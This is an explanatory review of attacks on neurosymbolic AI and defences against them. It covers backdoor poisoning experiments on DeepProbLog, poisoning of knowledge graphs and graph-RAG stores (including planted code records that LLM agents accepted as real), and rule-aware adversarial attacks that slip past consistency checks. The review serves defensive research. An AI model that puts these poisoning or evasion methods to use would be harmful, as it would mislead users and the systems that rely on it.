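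Wang and colleagues (2023) proved a result for limited data that bounds the share of concepts a network gets wrong by the share of answers it gets wrong. It covers networks that apply the same function separately to each part of the input. The task must also give a different answer for each concept when every part shows that same concept. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on are all different, but exclusive-or does not, because 0 and 0 give the same answer as 1 and 1. With k parts, the concept error is at most proportional to the answer error raised to the power 1/k, so it falls to zero as the answer error does, but may fall more slowly.

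To see where the power comes from, suppose a network misreads 1 percent of 3s as 8s. In the worst case, the answer is wrong only when both images are misread 3s, which happens in one in 10,000 pairs of 3s. An answer error of 0.0001 can therefore accompany a concept error of 0.01, its square root. With ordinary addition, most single mistakes also make the answer wrong, so the gap is usually smaller, but the theorem must also cover rules for which they don't.

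Designers have several ways to reduce the number of shortcuts when the conditions do not hold:

| Remedy | What it rules out | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Label some of the concepts | Readings that contradict the labels | Ruling out every shortcut may require labels for every combination of concepts |
| Add rules | Readings that break the new rules | Some tasks, such as addition, have no useful rule to add |
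| Train on a second task that uses the same concepts | Readings that fail either task | It needs more labels, and some pairs of tasks still leave shortcuts |
| Make the system reconstruct the image from its concepts | Readings that merge different concepts | Concepts can still swap places, and street scenes are hard to reconstruct |
| Process each object separately | Readings that mix up objects | Something has to find the objects in the image first |

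Labeling concepts is the most direct remedy, but it can be expensive. The overview by Marconato and colleagues reports results for four remedies, including concept labels, on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving images. None of the four removed all shortcuts.

### Finding shortcuts before and after training

Shortcuts do not lower the accuracy of the answers, so researchers need other ways to detect them. In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench, a benchmark suite for this purpose. It includes the 21-concept driving task that Corallo and colleagues attacked. In every rsbench task, the true concepts contain all the information needed for the answer, so incomplete rules can't explain why a network learns the wrong concepts.

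The suite includes countrss, a program that estimates the number of shortcuts in a task before anyone trains a network. It represents each mapping as a grid of zeros and ones, writes the conditions for correct answers as a logical formula, and uses a solver to estimate how many grids satisfy it. Marconato and colleagues note that the estimate assumes a network that keeps the concepts separate. Without this assumption, the formula would be far too large for current solvers.

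After training, researchers who have concept labels can compare them with the network's output. They can also measure collapse, the share of possible concepts that the network never outputs. If a network outputs only six of the ten digits, its collapse is 0.4. But a network that swaps 0s and 1s still outputs all ten, so its collapse is 0 despite the error.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) proved in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. One wrong mapping that fits is enough to prove that shortcuts exist, but proving that there are none may take a search that grows exponentially with the size of the task. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is generally harder, and finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes them is NP-hard. Their repair algorithm adds constraints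 one at a time until no shortcut is left, but it is not guaranteed to find the smallest set.

They also studied a quicker check, which tests whether swapping two concept values ever turns one valid mapping into another. If it does, the task has a shortcut, but a task with no such swap may still have one. Suppose a network learns the signs in rock, paper, scissors only from whether the first player beat the second. Swapping rock and paper would reverse the result of a game between them, and the other two swaps fail in the same way. But the network could read rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock, and still get every result right.

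### Why obeying the rules is weak evidence of integrity

A driving system must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Marconato and colleagues point out that a network can confuse the two without making a wrong decision, because both require it to stop. The system's accuracy and compliance with the rules then look perfect, but its explanations are misleading because it reports a red light when it stops for a pedestrian. If the developers reuse the network in an ambulance whose rules allow it to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

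An auditor therefore cannot conclude from a hybrid's obedience to its rules that nobody has tampered with its concepts. Wrong concepts don't prove tampering either, because they can arise without an attacker. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* describes a DeepProbLog system that learned good concepts on one task and then lost them while training on another. It kept high accuracy on the training examples for both tasks, including the old ones it practised again, so an auditor could not detect the same change from those scores if an attacker had caused it.

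Such an attack might not need false labels. In the addition example, someone who deleted 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 from the training data would bring back all 59 shortcuts, and every remaining label would still be true. The deletion would not determine which reading the network learned, so it might be better suited to causing unpredictable failures than to planting a particular failure. This hypothesis follows from the counting formula, and a small experiment could test it.

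One practical check is to train several networks and compare the concepts they learn. In a method called bears, Marconato and colleagues train five to ten networks and encourage them to find different shortcuts. If the networks disagree about pedestrians and red lights but agree about green lights, developers have reason to distrust the first two concepts. The method needs no concept labels, but it may be less useful against poisoned data, because an attacker could make all the networks agree on the same wrong concept.

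### Verifying the network and the rules together

Testing a system on 1,000 altered images shows only how it handles those images. Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a property holds for every image within a stated distance of the original. The property is usually robustness, meaning the system's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount, ε.

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of proof to systems that combine networks with probabilistic rules. The method compiles the rules into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications, as DeepProbLog does, and attaches it to the end of the network. The combined system is then a single calculation that existing verification software can handle. Given a range for each pixel, the software computes a range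 for every intermediate value and then for the probability of the answer.

Their driving example has two networks. One detects red lights and cars in front, and the other chooses whether to accelerate or brake. The rules say that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. If b and a are the probabilities of braking and accelerating, r is the probability of a red light and f that of a car in front, the probability that the outputs obey the rules is

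p = b + a(1 − r)(1 − f)

Suppose the software finds that small changes to an image can move b between 0.6 and 0.8, a between 0.2 and 0.4, r between 0.5 and 0.7, and f between 0.7 and 0.9. The lowest values of b and a and the highest values of r and f give a lower bound on p of 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.606. The opposite values give an upper bound of 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.86. Since p stays above 0.5, the software certifies the image.

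These bounds are slightly too wide because the calculation treats a and b as independent. Braking and accelerating are the only options, so a is always 1 − b, and the true range is 0.612 to 0.83. The difference can cause the software to fail to certify an image that meets the requirement. For example, if b can be as low as 0.48, a lies between 0.1 and 0.52, r is at most 0.7, and f is at most 0.8, then the calculated lower bound is 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.486, while the true minimum is 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.511. The software would not certify an image that violates the requirement, because the calculated range always contains the true one.

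Exact bounds take much more computation. When each input probability can vary independently within its range, p reaches its highest and lowest values with each input at either end of its range. With n inputs, there may be 2ⁿ combinations to check, which is 16 for four inputs and over a million for 20. Evaluating p from the original rules is also hard, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all the situations that satisfy them. Manginas and colleagues proved that these two difficulties together make the problem NP^#P-hard, meaning it combines a hard search with a hard counting problem at each step. Compiling the rules in advance handles the counting, but each image still requires a hard search.

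### How far verification reaches

Manginas and colleagues first tested their method on sums of two to six handwritten digits. For each image, they tried to prove that the correct sum would remain the most likely answer. With ε = 0.001, they certified 90.60 percent of two-digit sums and 76.67 percent of five-digit sums. A slower method, which used approximate bounds for the network but exact ones for the rules, certified 90.60 and 78.31 percent. Using approximate bounds for the rules too therefore reduced certification only slightly, and it was much faster. The slower method could not finish a single five-digit sum at ε = 0.01 within 72 hours. Marabou, an exact verifier, took an average of 314 seconds per image to check the digit network alone.

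They then applied the method to 240 × 320 colour images from real dashcams, using two networks of six layers each. Each image took about 0.09 seconds to check. The share that they could certify fell steeply as they allowed larger changes:

| Largest change to any pixel (ε) | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images certified | 96.82% | 92.68% | 82.64% | 6.21% | 0% |

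If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, one step of brightness in an ordinary digital photograph is about 0.004. The largest change in the table is a quarter of that step, and a sticker on a sign changes some pixels by hundreds of times as much. The 0 percent may result from bounds that are too wide, so it doesn't mean that an attack would succeed on every image. Manginas and colleagues expect that networks trained specifically for verification could be verified against much larger changes.

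The requirement in the driving experiment is also weaker than it sounds, because it is only that the two networks' outputs are consistent with the rules, not that they match the road. Suppose a change to the image hides a red light from both networks, so that b = 0.1, a = 0.9 and r = f = 0.05. Then p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.91, and the outputs obey the rules while the car drives through the light. A stronger requirement would also keep the probability of the red light above a threshold. The digit experiment avoids this problem because it checks for the correct sum.

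Certificates of this kind offer little protection against backdoors. They cover only small changes to each pixel, and a bright yellow square is a larger change, so a backdoored network could pass verification on every clean image in the test set. The certificates also cannot reveal a false rule. If someone changed the addition program to add one to every sum, the software could still prove that small changes to the image do not affect the program's answer.

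Other researchers verify requirements that a trained network helps to define. Checking that a car always stops for pedestrians, for example, requires a precise definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which a second network can supply. Marconato and colleagues warn that a reasoning shortcut in that second network would change which requirement the proof covers. If the network came from an outside supplier, an attacker there could make the same change deliberately.

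Manginas and colleagues verify trained networks with fixed weights that pass their outputs to the rules once. Planners such as HyLEAP are harder to verify this way because they call the network repeatedly during a search. In *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (2024), Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues concluded that existing techniques partly suffice for checking the neural and symbolic modules separately, but that some hybrid designs need modified or new techniques. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes that guarantees for neural networks still often depend on simplified assumptions or a lot of computation.

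### Checking each answer instead

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty if answers are easy to check. *Position* (2026) proposes running a checker on each of the network's answers. If the answer satisfies the constraints, the system returns it. If not, a reliable symbolic solver solves the problem instead. A sound checker rejects any invalid answer, even from a backdoored network, just as Lean rejects invalid proofs from AlphaProof.

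In the paper's Sudoku example, a neural solver called AKOrN gets 89.5 percent of unusually difficult puzzles right, and the symbolic solver would handle the remaining 10.5 percent. Checking a finished grid takes less than a microsecond, while the network takes about 10 milliseconds to fill one in. An attacker could still slow the system down by making the network fail more often, which would send more puzzles to the symbolic solver.

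This guarantee is stronger than a robustness certificate because it holds however much an attacker changes the network's input. But it requires a complete set of constraints and a trustworthy statement of the problem. For example, a Sudoku checker can compare the finished grid with the printed clues. If another network has read those clues from a photograph and mistaken a 3 for an 8, the checker will approve a solution to the misread puzzle.

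## Experiments that poison the training data or the knowledge base

Reachability limits how well some backdoors can work, but only experiments can show whether an attack comes close to that limit and whether a network without rules would have done any worse. The most complete experiment so far is the DeepProbLog study by Corallo and colleagues, who poisoned the training data and left the rules intact. Other researchers have corrupted the knowledge itself, but mostly in systems that only look facts up, where a false fact can make an answer wrong but cannot change any weights.

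### The same backdoors with and without rules

Corallo and colleagues trained models in pairs, with the same visual encoder (the layers that turn an image into internal features), data and training procedure. One model in each pair was a plain network, which ended in an ordinary layer that mapped the features to an answer. The other used DeepProbLog, which turned the features into probabilities for concepts and derived the answer from those with a logic program. Any consistent difference between the two should therefore come from the rules.

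The experiments used the same four tasks as the reachability calculations. In the first two, the model adds or multiplies a handwritten digit and a known context number. In the third, it names a garment that goes with a known one, and in the fourth, it chooses a car's actions from a street scene.

The attacker is a dishonest data supplier who can alter a tenth of the training examples but has no access to the context, the rules or the training procedure. In each poisoned example, the attacker adds a trigger to the image and replaces the final answer with a false one. A targeted attack gives every poisoned example the same false answer, while an untargeted attack moves each answer to the next one in the list. The study used four kinds of trigger:

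- BadNet puts a small fixed patch on the image.
- WaNet warps the whole image slightly.
- FTrojan changes some of the image's spatial frequencies, which spreads a faint pattern across it.
- ReFool blends in a reflection, like one in a window pane.

The researchers averaged each experiment's results over five random seeds. DeepProbLog is entangled during this training because the false answers reach the encoder through the rules.

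These are the success rates of some of the targeted attacks with the patch trigger:

| Task | Attacker's target | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 9 | 0.998 | 0.098 |
| Addition | 13 | 0.999 | 0.101 |
| Multiplication | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Multiplication | 13 | 0.599 | 0.000 |
| Clothing | Bag | 0.999 | 0.816 |
| Clothing | T-shirt | 0.994 | 0.588 |
| Driving | Stop | 0.979 | 0.984 |
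| Driving | Forward and stop | 0.997 | 0.000 |

The results differ between targets because the encoder receives the image but not the context. If the target is a sum of 9, a poisoned example with a context of 2 trains the encoder to read the triggered image as a 7, and one with a context of 5 trains it to read the image as a 4. No single digit fits all the examples, so the attack's success stays near this target's reachability of about 0.1. If the target is a product of 0, the poisoned examples all favour reading the image as a 0, and the attack works as well as it does on the plain network.

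In the driving task, the program has no trusted context that could contradict a false "stop", so the rules blocked only the impossible command.

Corallo and colleagues conclude that DeepProbLog is more robust than the plain network on average. That average is of limited use to a defender because the attacker picks the target. An attacker who wants a car to keep driving would choose "forward", and that attack succeeded in 97.3 percent of cases against DeepProbLog and 97.9 percent against the plain network.

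Ordinary tests would not have exposed the patch, because the poisoned DeepProbLog models still got 98.6 to 98.8 percent of the arithmetic right on images without it, about the same as a model trained on clean data.

### Attacks that accept any wrong answer

The rules helped much less against untargeted attacks. In each pair below, the plain network's success rate comes first and DeepProbLog's second:

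| Task | Patch | Warp | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.984, 0.926 | 0.556, 0.864 | 0.820, 0.832 |
| Multiplication | 0.798, 0.516 | 0.833, 0.006 | 0.912, 0.127 |
| Clothing | 0.997, 0.783 | 0.983, 0.738 | 0.976, 0.763 |
| Driving | 0.946, 0.957 | 0.441, 0.429 | 0.832, 0.815 |

For addition with the warped images, DeepProbLog did clearly worse than the plain network. The network's results varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 0.242), so five runs alone would be weak evidence. But Corallo and colleagues also tried other warps on a separate validation set, and the gap appeared again with the gentler warp. Across three grid sizes, that attack succeeded 40 to 56 percent of the time on the network and 76 to 85 percent on DeepProbLog. With the warp twice as strong, it succeeded 86 to 89 percent of the time on both models.

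A likely reason is that the rules make this backdoor easier to learn, though the paper does not test this. Raising every poisoned sum by one has the same effect as reading a triggered 3 as a 4, whatever the other digit is. DeepProbLog's program derives this shift from each example and gives the encoder a consistent training signal, so the encoder has about ten readings to learn. The plain network has to learn the same shift from a hundred combinations of digits. The rules that help DeepProbLog learn addition from few clean examples would then also help it learn the backdoor from poisoned ones, at least when the trigger is faint.

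Multiplication looks like the exception, with success rates as low as 0.006. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible outputs, which makes it hard for the attack to find a mapping that fits the rules. Their relabelling method also seems to matter. If the labels run through the whole numbers in order, 3 × 8 = 24 becomes 25, and no digit times 8 is 25. The same happens in almost every context except 1, so most of the poisoned examples had labels that the program could never derive. The rules would not hinder an attacker who chose false products that the program could derive, since a wrong digit gives a wrong product in every context but 0. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that multiplication resists untargeted attacks.

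### The encoder still learns the trigger

Corallo and colleagues plotted the encoder's internal features and found that triggered images formed their own cluster in DeepProbLog too, whether or not the attack succeeded. A low success rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the rules kept the encoder from learning the trigger. The cluster was already visible with 1 percent of the data poisoned, a smaller share than in the plain network.

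When the target was a T-shirt, the attack worked more than 99 percent of the time with the four garments that go with a T-shirt, and never with the other six. The encoder had learned to output "T-shirt" whenever the trigger was present, and the rules discarded that output when it didn't match the other garment. In the untargeted attack on the addition task, the answers shifted by one, as the attacker intended, and every shifted answer was a valid sum.

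This limits what a buyer can conclude from a blocked attack. If a shop reused the garment encoder in a catalogue without the rule about matching clothes, the trigger would probably work on every item. Changing the rules to allow more combinations could have the same effect. Both are inferences from the cluster and the context results, since the study did not test moving an encoder between programs.

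The smallest success rates may not reflect any effect of the trigger. The paper defines the rate to exclude examples whose correct answer is already the target, but the published breakdown appears to include them. For a target product of 0, it counts 1,033 examples with a context of 0, where the correct answer is always 0. If such examples are included, a trigger with no effect would score about 0.19 when the target is a product of 0 and 0.10 when it is a sum of 9. FTrojan, which failed on both arithmetic tasks, scored almost exactly these rates on both models.

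DeepProbLog's 0.098 for a sum of 9 is therefore no higher than an inert trigger would score. The patch still had an effect, because its success ranged from 0.003 with a context of 0 to 0.303 with a context of 4, while an inert trigger would score about 0.1 in every context. The effect is clearer for a sum of 13, where an inert trigger would score about 0.06 and the patch scored 0.101, close to the most that one fixed digit can achieve. This problem doesn't affect the zeros for impossible targets or the rates near 1.

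### What the backdoor study leaves open

FTrojan's failure on arithmetic remains unexplained. With the same settings, it reached 0.604 on plain digit recognition, though results varied widely between runs, and it worked on the driving task. Because it failed on both models, its results can't be used to judge the value of the rules in arithmetic. Some of the plain network's averages also include failed runs. Its average of 0.599 for a product of 13 has a standard deviation of 0.489, which is what three successes and two failures in five runs would produce.

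The study covers one framework, and the attacker alters only one image per example. Many hybrid tasks use several images, and if an attacker could put triggers on two digits at once, the second digit would no longer provide trusted context. Evidence on other frameworks is only beginning to appear. *How Robust Is Neural-Symbolic Model Logic Tensor Networks Against Clean-Label Data Poisoning* (Chiru, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, examines attacks on logic tensor networks in which the poisoned examples keep their true labels. Results for DeepProbLog may not carry over, because logic tensor networks use the rules as a training penalty and don't necessarily apply them to each answer afterwards.

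Corallo and colleagues also let the attacker falsify only final answers. They suggest that an attacker who could falsify concept labels too might get past the rules with false but consistent concepts. This creates a trade-off for designers, because labelling some of the concepts is the most direct remedy for reasoning shortcuts but would also give a dishonest supplier more labels to corrupt.

In every run, the rules were correct and the attacker could not change them. The study therefore doesn't test whether an attacker can manipulate the network indirectly through its knowledge base, a form of attack the BSI study had described in theory.

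### Faulty knowledge in entangled systems

The closest evidence on false rules comes from a programming accident. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) examines Scallop, a framework that, like DeepProbLog, trains a network through a logic program. It compares Scallop with a simpler arrangement in which a ready-made model, Gemini, supplies the symbols and the program only reasons with them. In classifying leaves, Scallop gave far more correct answers. People checked the symbols behind the answers that only Scallop got right and found that most of its advantage came from wrong symbols that happened to lead to the right answer.

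Part of the problem was that the program was incomplete. In a task about family relationships, Gemini identified the relationships correctly, but the program derived the wrong answer from them. Scallop produced a false fact, that Benjamin is the son of Timothy, and the program then derived the right answer. Training had rewarded the network for compensating for the fault in the rules.

If someone planted such a fault, the finished system might pass every test of its answers even though its concepts were wrong. But nobody attacked Scallop in this work, and the flaws in its programs were accidental.

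Researchers have deliberately corrupted the facts that a learner trains on. These facts are usually stored in a knowledge graph as triples such as (Zoe Saldana, born in, USA). In *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (2021), Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues added and deleted triples to mislead models that predict missing facts from numerical representations of the graph, without explicit rules.

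*Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) includes two systems that couple learning and reasoning, RNNLogic and NCRL. Both learn rules from a knowledge graph and apply them to infer missing facts. Learning and reasoning are coupled in training because the stored facts shape the learned rules, and those rules determine what the system infers from the facts.

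One sound rule in such a graph is that a person born in a city was born in the country that contains it. Deleting the triple about Zoe Saldana removes one piece of support for this rule. Adding a false triple that says the Canadian-born James Cameron was born in the USA could support a bad rule, that people are born in the country where they studied. Zhao and colleagues deleted triples that supported reliable rules, or added triples that followed from rules they had deliberately corrupted, until they had changed 10 percent of the graph. They scored each system by the share of test facts that it ranked among its ten most likely candidates.

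On WN18RR, a graph of relations between English words, the deletions cut RNNLogic's score from 52.5 to 36.3 percent, while random deletions cut it only to 46.6. The additions cut NCRL's score from 60.9 to 43.7 percent, while random additions cut it to 53.0. The same additions lowered the score of TransE, a simple method without rules, by about seven points and hardly affected a graph neural network. These results suggest that a model that learns explicit rules can be easier to mislead than one that doesn't.

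The damage varied with the type of change and the graph. Deletions did not harm NCRL on WN18RR, and additions lowered its score by only five points on a denser graph of general facts. Zhao and colleagues also used NCRL to choose the triples, which may have made the attack more effective against it. When they used RNNLogic instead, NCRL's score on WN18RR still fell to 48.0 percent, so choosing the triples with NCRL explains only part of the damage. Ten percent of WN18RR is nearly 8,700 triples, which is a lot for an intruder to change unnoticed.

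### False facts in graphs that language models consult

Most recent work on poisoned knowledge concerns more loosely coupled systems, in which a language model retrieves facts relevant to a question from a graph and composes an answer. Because these systems look facts up when they answer, restoring a corrupted graph undoes the damage, but an attacker also needs far fewer false facts.

In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) added at most 20 triples per question to graphs that held about 4,200 triples each. Their attacker could see the graph but not the system that used it, and didn't know the right answers. In their example, a user asks in which country *Manchester by the Sea* was filmed, and one extra link between Manchester and England is enough to lead the system to answer "United Kingdom".

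Of the four systems tested, RoG was the worst affected on a standard set of questions. Its F1 score, which combines the accuracy and completeness of its answers, fell from 70.3 to 38.1, whereas random false triples lowered it only to 67.4. RoG's output still included a correct answer for 76 percent of the questions, down from 86 percent, so the attack often added wrong answers without removing the right one.

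Another system, GCR, lost only about 10 percent of its F1 score. It uses a model trained on the graph to propose answers and a general-purpose language model to choose among them. Zhao and colleagues think this separation protects it, which is plausible, since the second model may have learned the answer in training. But they built the false chains with RoG's language model, which could have made RoG look weaker by comparison. Across the four systems, at least one false triple reached the language model in over 90 percent of the attacked questions. Language models that were better at reasoning over graphs were also more easily misled.

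In other lookup systems, a language model builds the graph from documents, and the attacker can alter only the text. This extra step gives some protection. *KEPo* (2026) reports that ordinary poisoned passages work poorly because they end up in isolated parts of the graph, which the system seldom retrieves. Its own attack succeeds by linking false claims to existing knowledge as if the facts had since changed. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) likewise reports that the graph weakens older attacks but lets one poisoned text affect many questions. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), edits to less than 0.05 percent of the text reduced accuracy from 95 to 50 percent. As with DeepProbLog, the structure gave much less protection against attacks designed to fit it than against attacks that ignored it.

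In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) used a much larger graph, a 42-million-node map of a company's software that AI agents query while answering programmers' questions. The researchers added three invented functions, one of which supposedly cleaned user input before it reached a database. They then asked nine language models whether the code was protected against malicious database commands. In the main trials, the models received the same false records through a query tool and accepted the protection as real in all 269 completed trials. A repeat with a live database gave similar results.

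Acceptance depended heavily on the wording of the question, and fell to 3, 7 and 55 percent when the researchers asked three of the models for a general assessment of the code's security. None of the three models accepted records with suspicious names, and models mostly rejected false records that recommended obviously unsafe code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, and the exact rates may not hold for those.

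### Checking facts before the reasoner uses them

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested several defences. Read-only access stopped direct changes to the graph. Letting agents compare the graph with a second source cut acceptance from 100 percent to between 0 and 25 percent, but stronger instructions in the system prompt had no effect. Showing agents the graph's earlier state helped them spot invented functions, but did almost nothing when the attacker had edited the description of a real function, because the models treated the edit as a normal update.

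A language model can also put a false fact into the knowledge base by misreading a document. In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed a gate that checks what a model writes before a symbolic program reasons from it. The gate accepts only basic facts and rules that the source supports, and it rejects any conclusion that the program should derive. In the traffic example, a model could submit "the sign ahead is a stop sign" but not "the car may drive on". Li and colleagues proved that this restriction keeps such conclusions out whatever the model proposes. They also inserted forbidden conclusions into recorded proposals, and the answers stayed the same.

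The basic facts are harder to protect. In a test on questions about contracts, the model DeepSeek read the text twice, separately, and the two readings were compared. Checking each fact against the text again removed a quarter of the wrong answers that the comparison had missed, but the system also declined to answer more often. Those errors were ordinary misreadings, not the result of an attack. This extra check also relies on a language model, which can repeat the earlier mistake, and if an attacker has altered the contract itself, even a perfectly accurate check will approve the false fact.

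## Experiments that attack inputs during use

Evasion attacks on a hybrid system usually target the neural module, and the symbolic module may limit the harm. For example, a rule that eight-sided signs are stop signs could expose the error if the network labels one as a speed limit sign. A planner could search several steps ahead and find that an action the network rates highly leads to a bad outcome.

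Researchers have tested rules mainly on photographs and planning mainly on the board game Go. In both cases, the results depend a lot on whether the attack was adaptive, meaning that the attacker designed it with knowledge of the defence. Gürel, Qi and colleagues noted in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (2021) that adaptive attacks have defeated many defences for neural networks.

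### Weighing a sign classifier against rules

Gürel and colleagues' defence, KEMLP, adds smaller detectors for the shapes and contents of signs to an ordinary sign classifier. Two kinds of rule connect the detectors to the answer. Permissive rules specify evidence that is enough for a label, so a sign bearing the word STOP is a stop sign, while preventative rules specify evidence that a label requires, such as eight sides for a stop sign.

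Each rule has a weight, and so does the classifier. For each possible answer o, KEMLP computes

score(o) = b(o) + w[o matches the classifier] + Σ wᵢ[permissive rule i holds] + Σ wⱼ[preventative rule j holds]

where a bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, and b(o) allows for some answers being more common than others. The probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score. Gürel and colleagues fitted the weights to examples, with a setting for how common they expected attacks to be.

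Suppose that the classifier has a weight of 2, each of the two rules above has a weight of 2.5, and b is 0:

| Situation | Classifier's label | Word STOP found | Eight sides found | Score for "stop" | Score for "not stop" | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign fool only the classifier | Not stop | Yes | Yes | 5 | 4.5 | 0.62 |
| The classifier takes a speed limit for a stop sign | Stop | No | No | 4.5 | 5 | 0.38 |
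| Stickers on a stop sign fool the classifier and hide the word | Not stop | No | Yes | 5 | 7 | 0.12 |

The rules correct the classifier in the first two situations but not in the last. The shape detector still works there but doesn't help, because the rule about eight sides holds whichever answer is right. An attacker who knew these rules would therefore concentrate on the classifier and the word.

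Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP on 12 types of German traffic sign from a standard collection called GTSRB. In one set of attacks, the attacker could change every pixel by up to a fixed number of brightness steps, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They ran the attacks on a plain classifier and on classifiers with adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. These are the accuracies for the plain classifier and for one that had trained on changes of up to 8 steps:

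| Largest change to any pixel | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 99.4% | 67.3% | 43.1% | 13.5% | 3.6% |
| Plain classifier with KEMLP | 98.3% | 85.4% | 71.8% | 48.9% | 26.1% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 93.7% | 84.2% | 71.8% | 43.2% | 13.0% |
| Adversarially trained classifier with KEMLP | 96.8% | 92.1% | 81.6% | 59.2% | 30.6% |

At 8 steps, adding rules to the plain classifier helped exactly as much as adversarial training, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by less. The two methods also worked well together. Against stickers on stop signs, the plain classifier scored 5 percent alone and 87.5 percent with KEMLP. All the sticker scores are multiples of 2.5 percent, which suggests that this test used only about 40 images.

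These attacks were not adaptive. Gürel and colleagues computed them from the gradients of the main classifier, so the altered images were not designed to fool the detectors. In other attacks, the attacker trained a copy of either the classifier or the whole pipeline and attacked the copy. Attacking a copy of the whole pipeline takes some account of the rules, and KEMLP still did better than the classifiers alone. But an attack computed on a copy is often weaker against the original. A stricter test would compute the attack through the classifier and all the detectors together.

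Gürel and colleagues also proved that enough detectors can make KEMLP almost perfectly accurate. In the simplest case, the main classifier is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones, and there are n detectors of each kind. Let t be the rate at which a word detector finds the word on stop signs, and f the rate at which it wrongly finds the word on other signs, with equivalent rates for the shape detectors. The accuracy is then at least

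1 − e^(−2n(t − f)²)

With ten detectors of each kind, t = 0.8 and f = 0.3, the guarantee is 99.3 percent. The theorem assumes that the detectors err independently, but an adaptive attacker looks for a single change to the image that makes many of them fail together. The attacker may also lower t. If t fell to 0.4, the guarantee would drop to 18 percent even if the errors stayed independent. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combines networks and rules in a related way to obtain formal certificates.

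### When the attacker knows the rules

In *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022) tested their networks against attackers who knew the rules. The networks give each photograph several labels, such as "cat" and "animal". During training, a fuzzy-logic penalty like the one in logic tensor networks discourages labels that break the rules. After training, the system computes the same penalty for every new photograph and refuses to answer if it exceeds a threshold.

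For example, suppose the rules are that every cat is an animal, every motorbike is a vehicle and no vehicle is an animal. An attacker alters a photograph of a motorbike until the network gives 0.9 for "cat", 0.1 for "animal", 0.1 for "motorbike" and 0.8 for "vehicle". The penalty for the rule about cats is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. The other two rules add 0.02 and 0.08, for a total of 0.91. The system rejects the photograph because the total is above the threshold of 0.5.

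An attacker who knows the rules would also raise "animal" to 0.9 and lower "vehicle" to 0.1. Each rule then contributes 0.09, the total is 0.27, and the system accepts the motorbike as a cat. Melacci and colleagues automated this by having the attacker minimise

(score of a true label) − (score of a false label) + a × (penalty for broken rules)

where a sets how much effort goes into obeying the rules. With a = 0, the attacker ignores them.

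The experiments used three collections of photographs. One has 33 labels for animals and their properties, CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and 20 broader groups, and PASCAL-Part labels 20 kinds of object and 44 kinds of part. Training with the rules slightly improved accuracy on clean images. In the networks with more trainable layers, for example, it raised accuracy on the main labels from 98.5 to 99.1 percent for animals and from 60.5 to 61.6 percent for CIFAR-100.

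Rejection improved the results on all three collections when attackers ignored the rules and worked from a copy of the network. The scoring counts a rejected attack as a correct answer, even though a car that refuses to read a sign still has to decide whether to stop. These results therefore show how often the system avoided being fooled, rather than how often it recognised the object.

Attackers with full access to the network and its rules did much more damage. Rejection still helped, but far less, and Melacci and colleagues note that their adaptive attack always escapes detection if it can change the image enough. On the animal photographs, attackers had to change images more to cause the same loss of accuracy in networks trained with the rules as in those trained without them. On CIFAR-100, this was true only for small changes.

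Another weakness of CIFAR-100 was that its rules mostly state which group each class belongs to. An attack that produced a false class often produced the matching group as well, even when the attacker had not tried to. This resembles the DeepProbLog backdoors that succeeded when the attacker's target was compatible with the rules. For the animal photographs, Melacci and colleagues found that a larger set of rules gave better protection against attackers who ignored the rules, but they found no clear trend for attackers who knew them.

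How reassuring this is depends on whether attackers can learn the rules. Melacci and colleagues think many could not. But their animal rules come from a published benchmark, and the CIFAR-100 rules follow the dataset's public list of groups. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) also argues that attackers in many fields could learn such constraints from data. An attacker who can collect similar photographs may therefore be able to learn the rules without stealing the knowledge base.

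Obeying the rules makes an attack harder to compute. Mahmood and Elhamifar report in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (2024) that an attack on one label often changes others by accident. If the attacker tries to hold the other labels fixed, the gradients for the two aims point in nearly opposite directions, which weakens the attack. Their method addresses this by accounting for the labels' meanings. The attack in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) also changes related labels together, so that a consistency check does not detect it.

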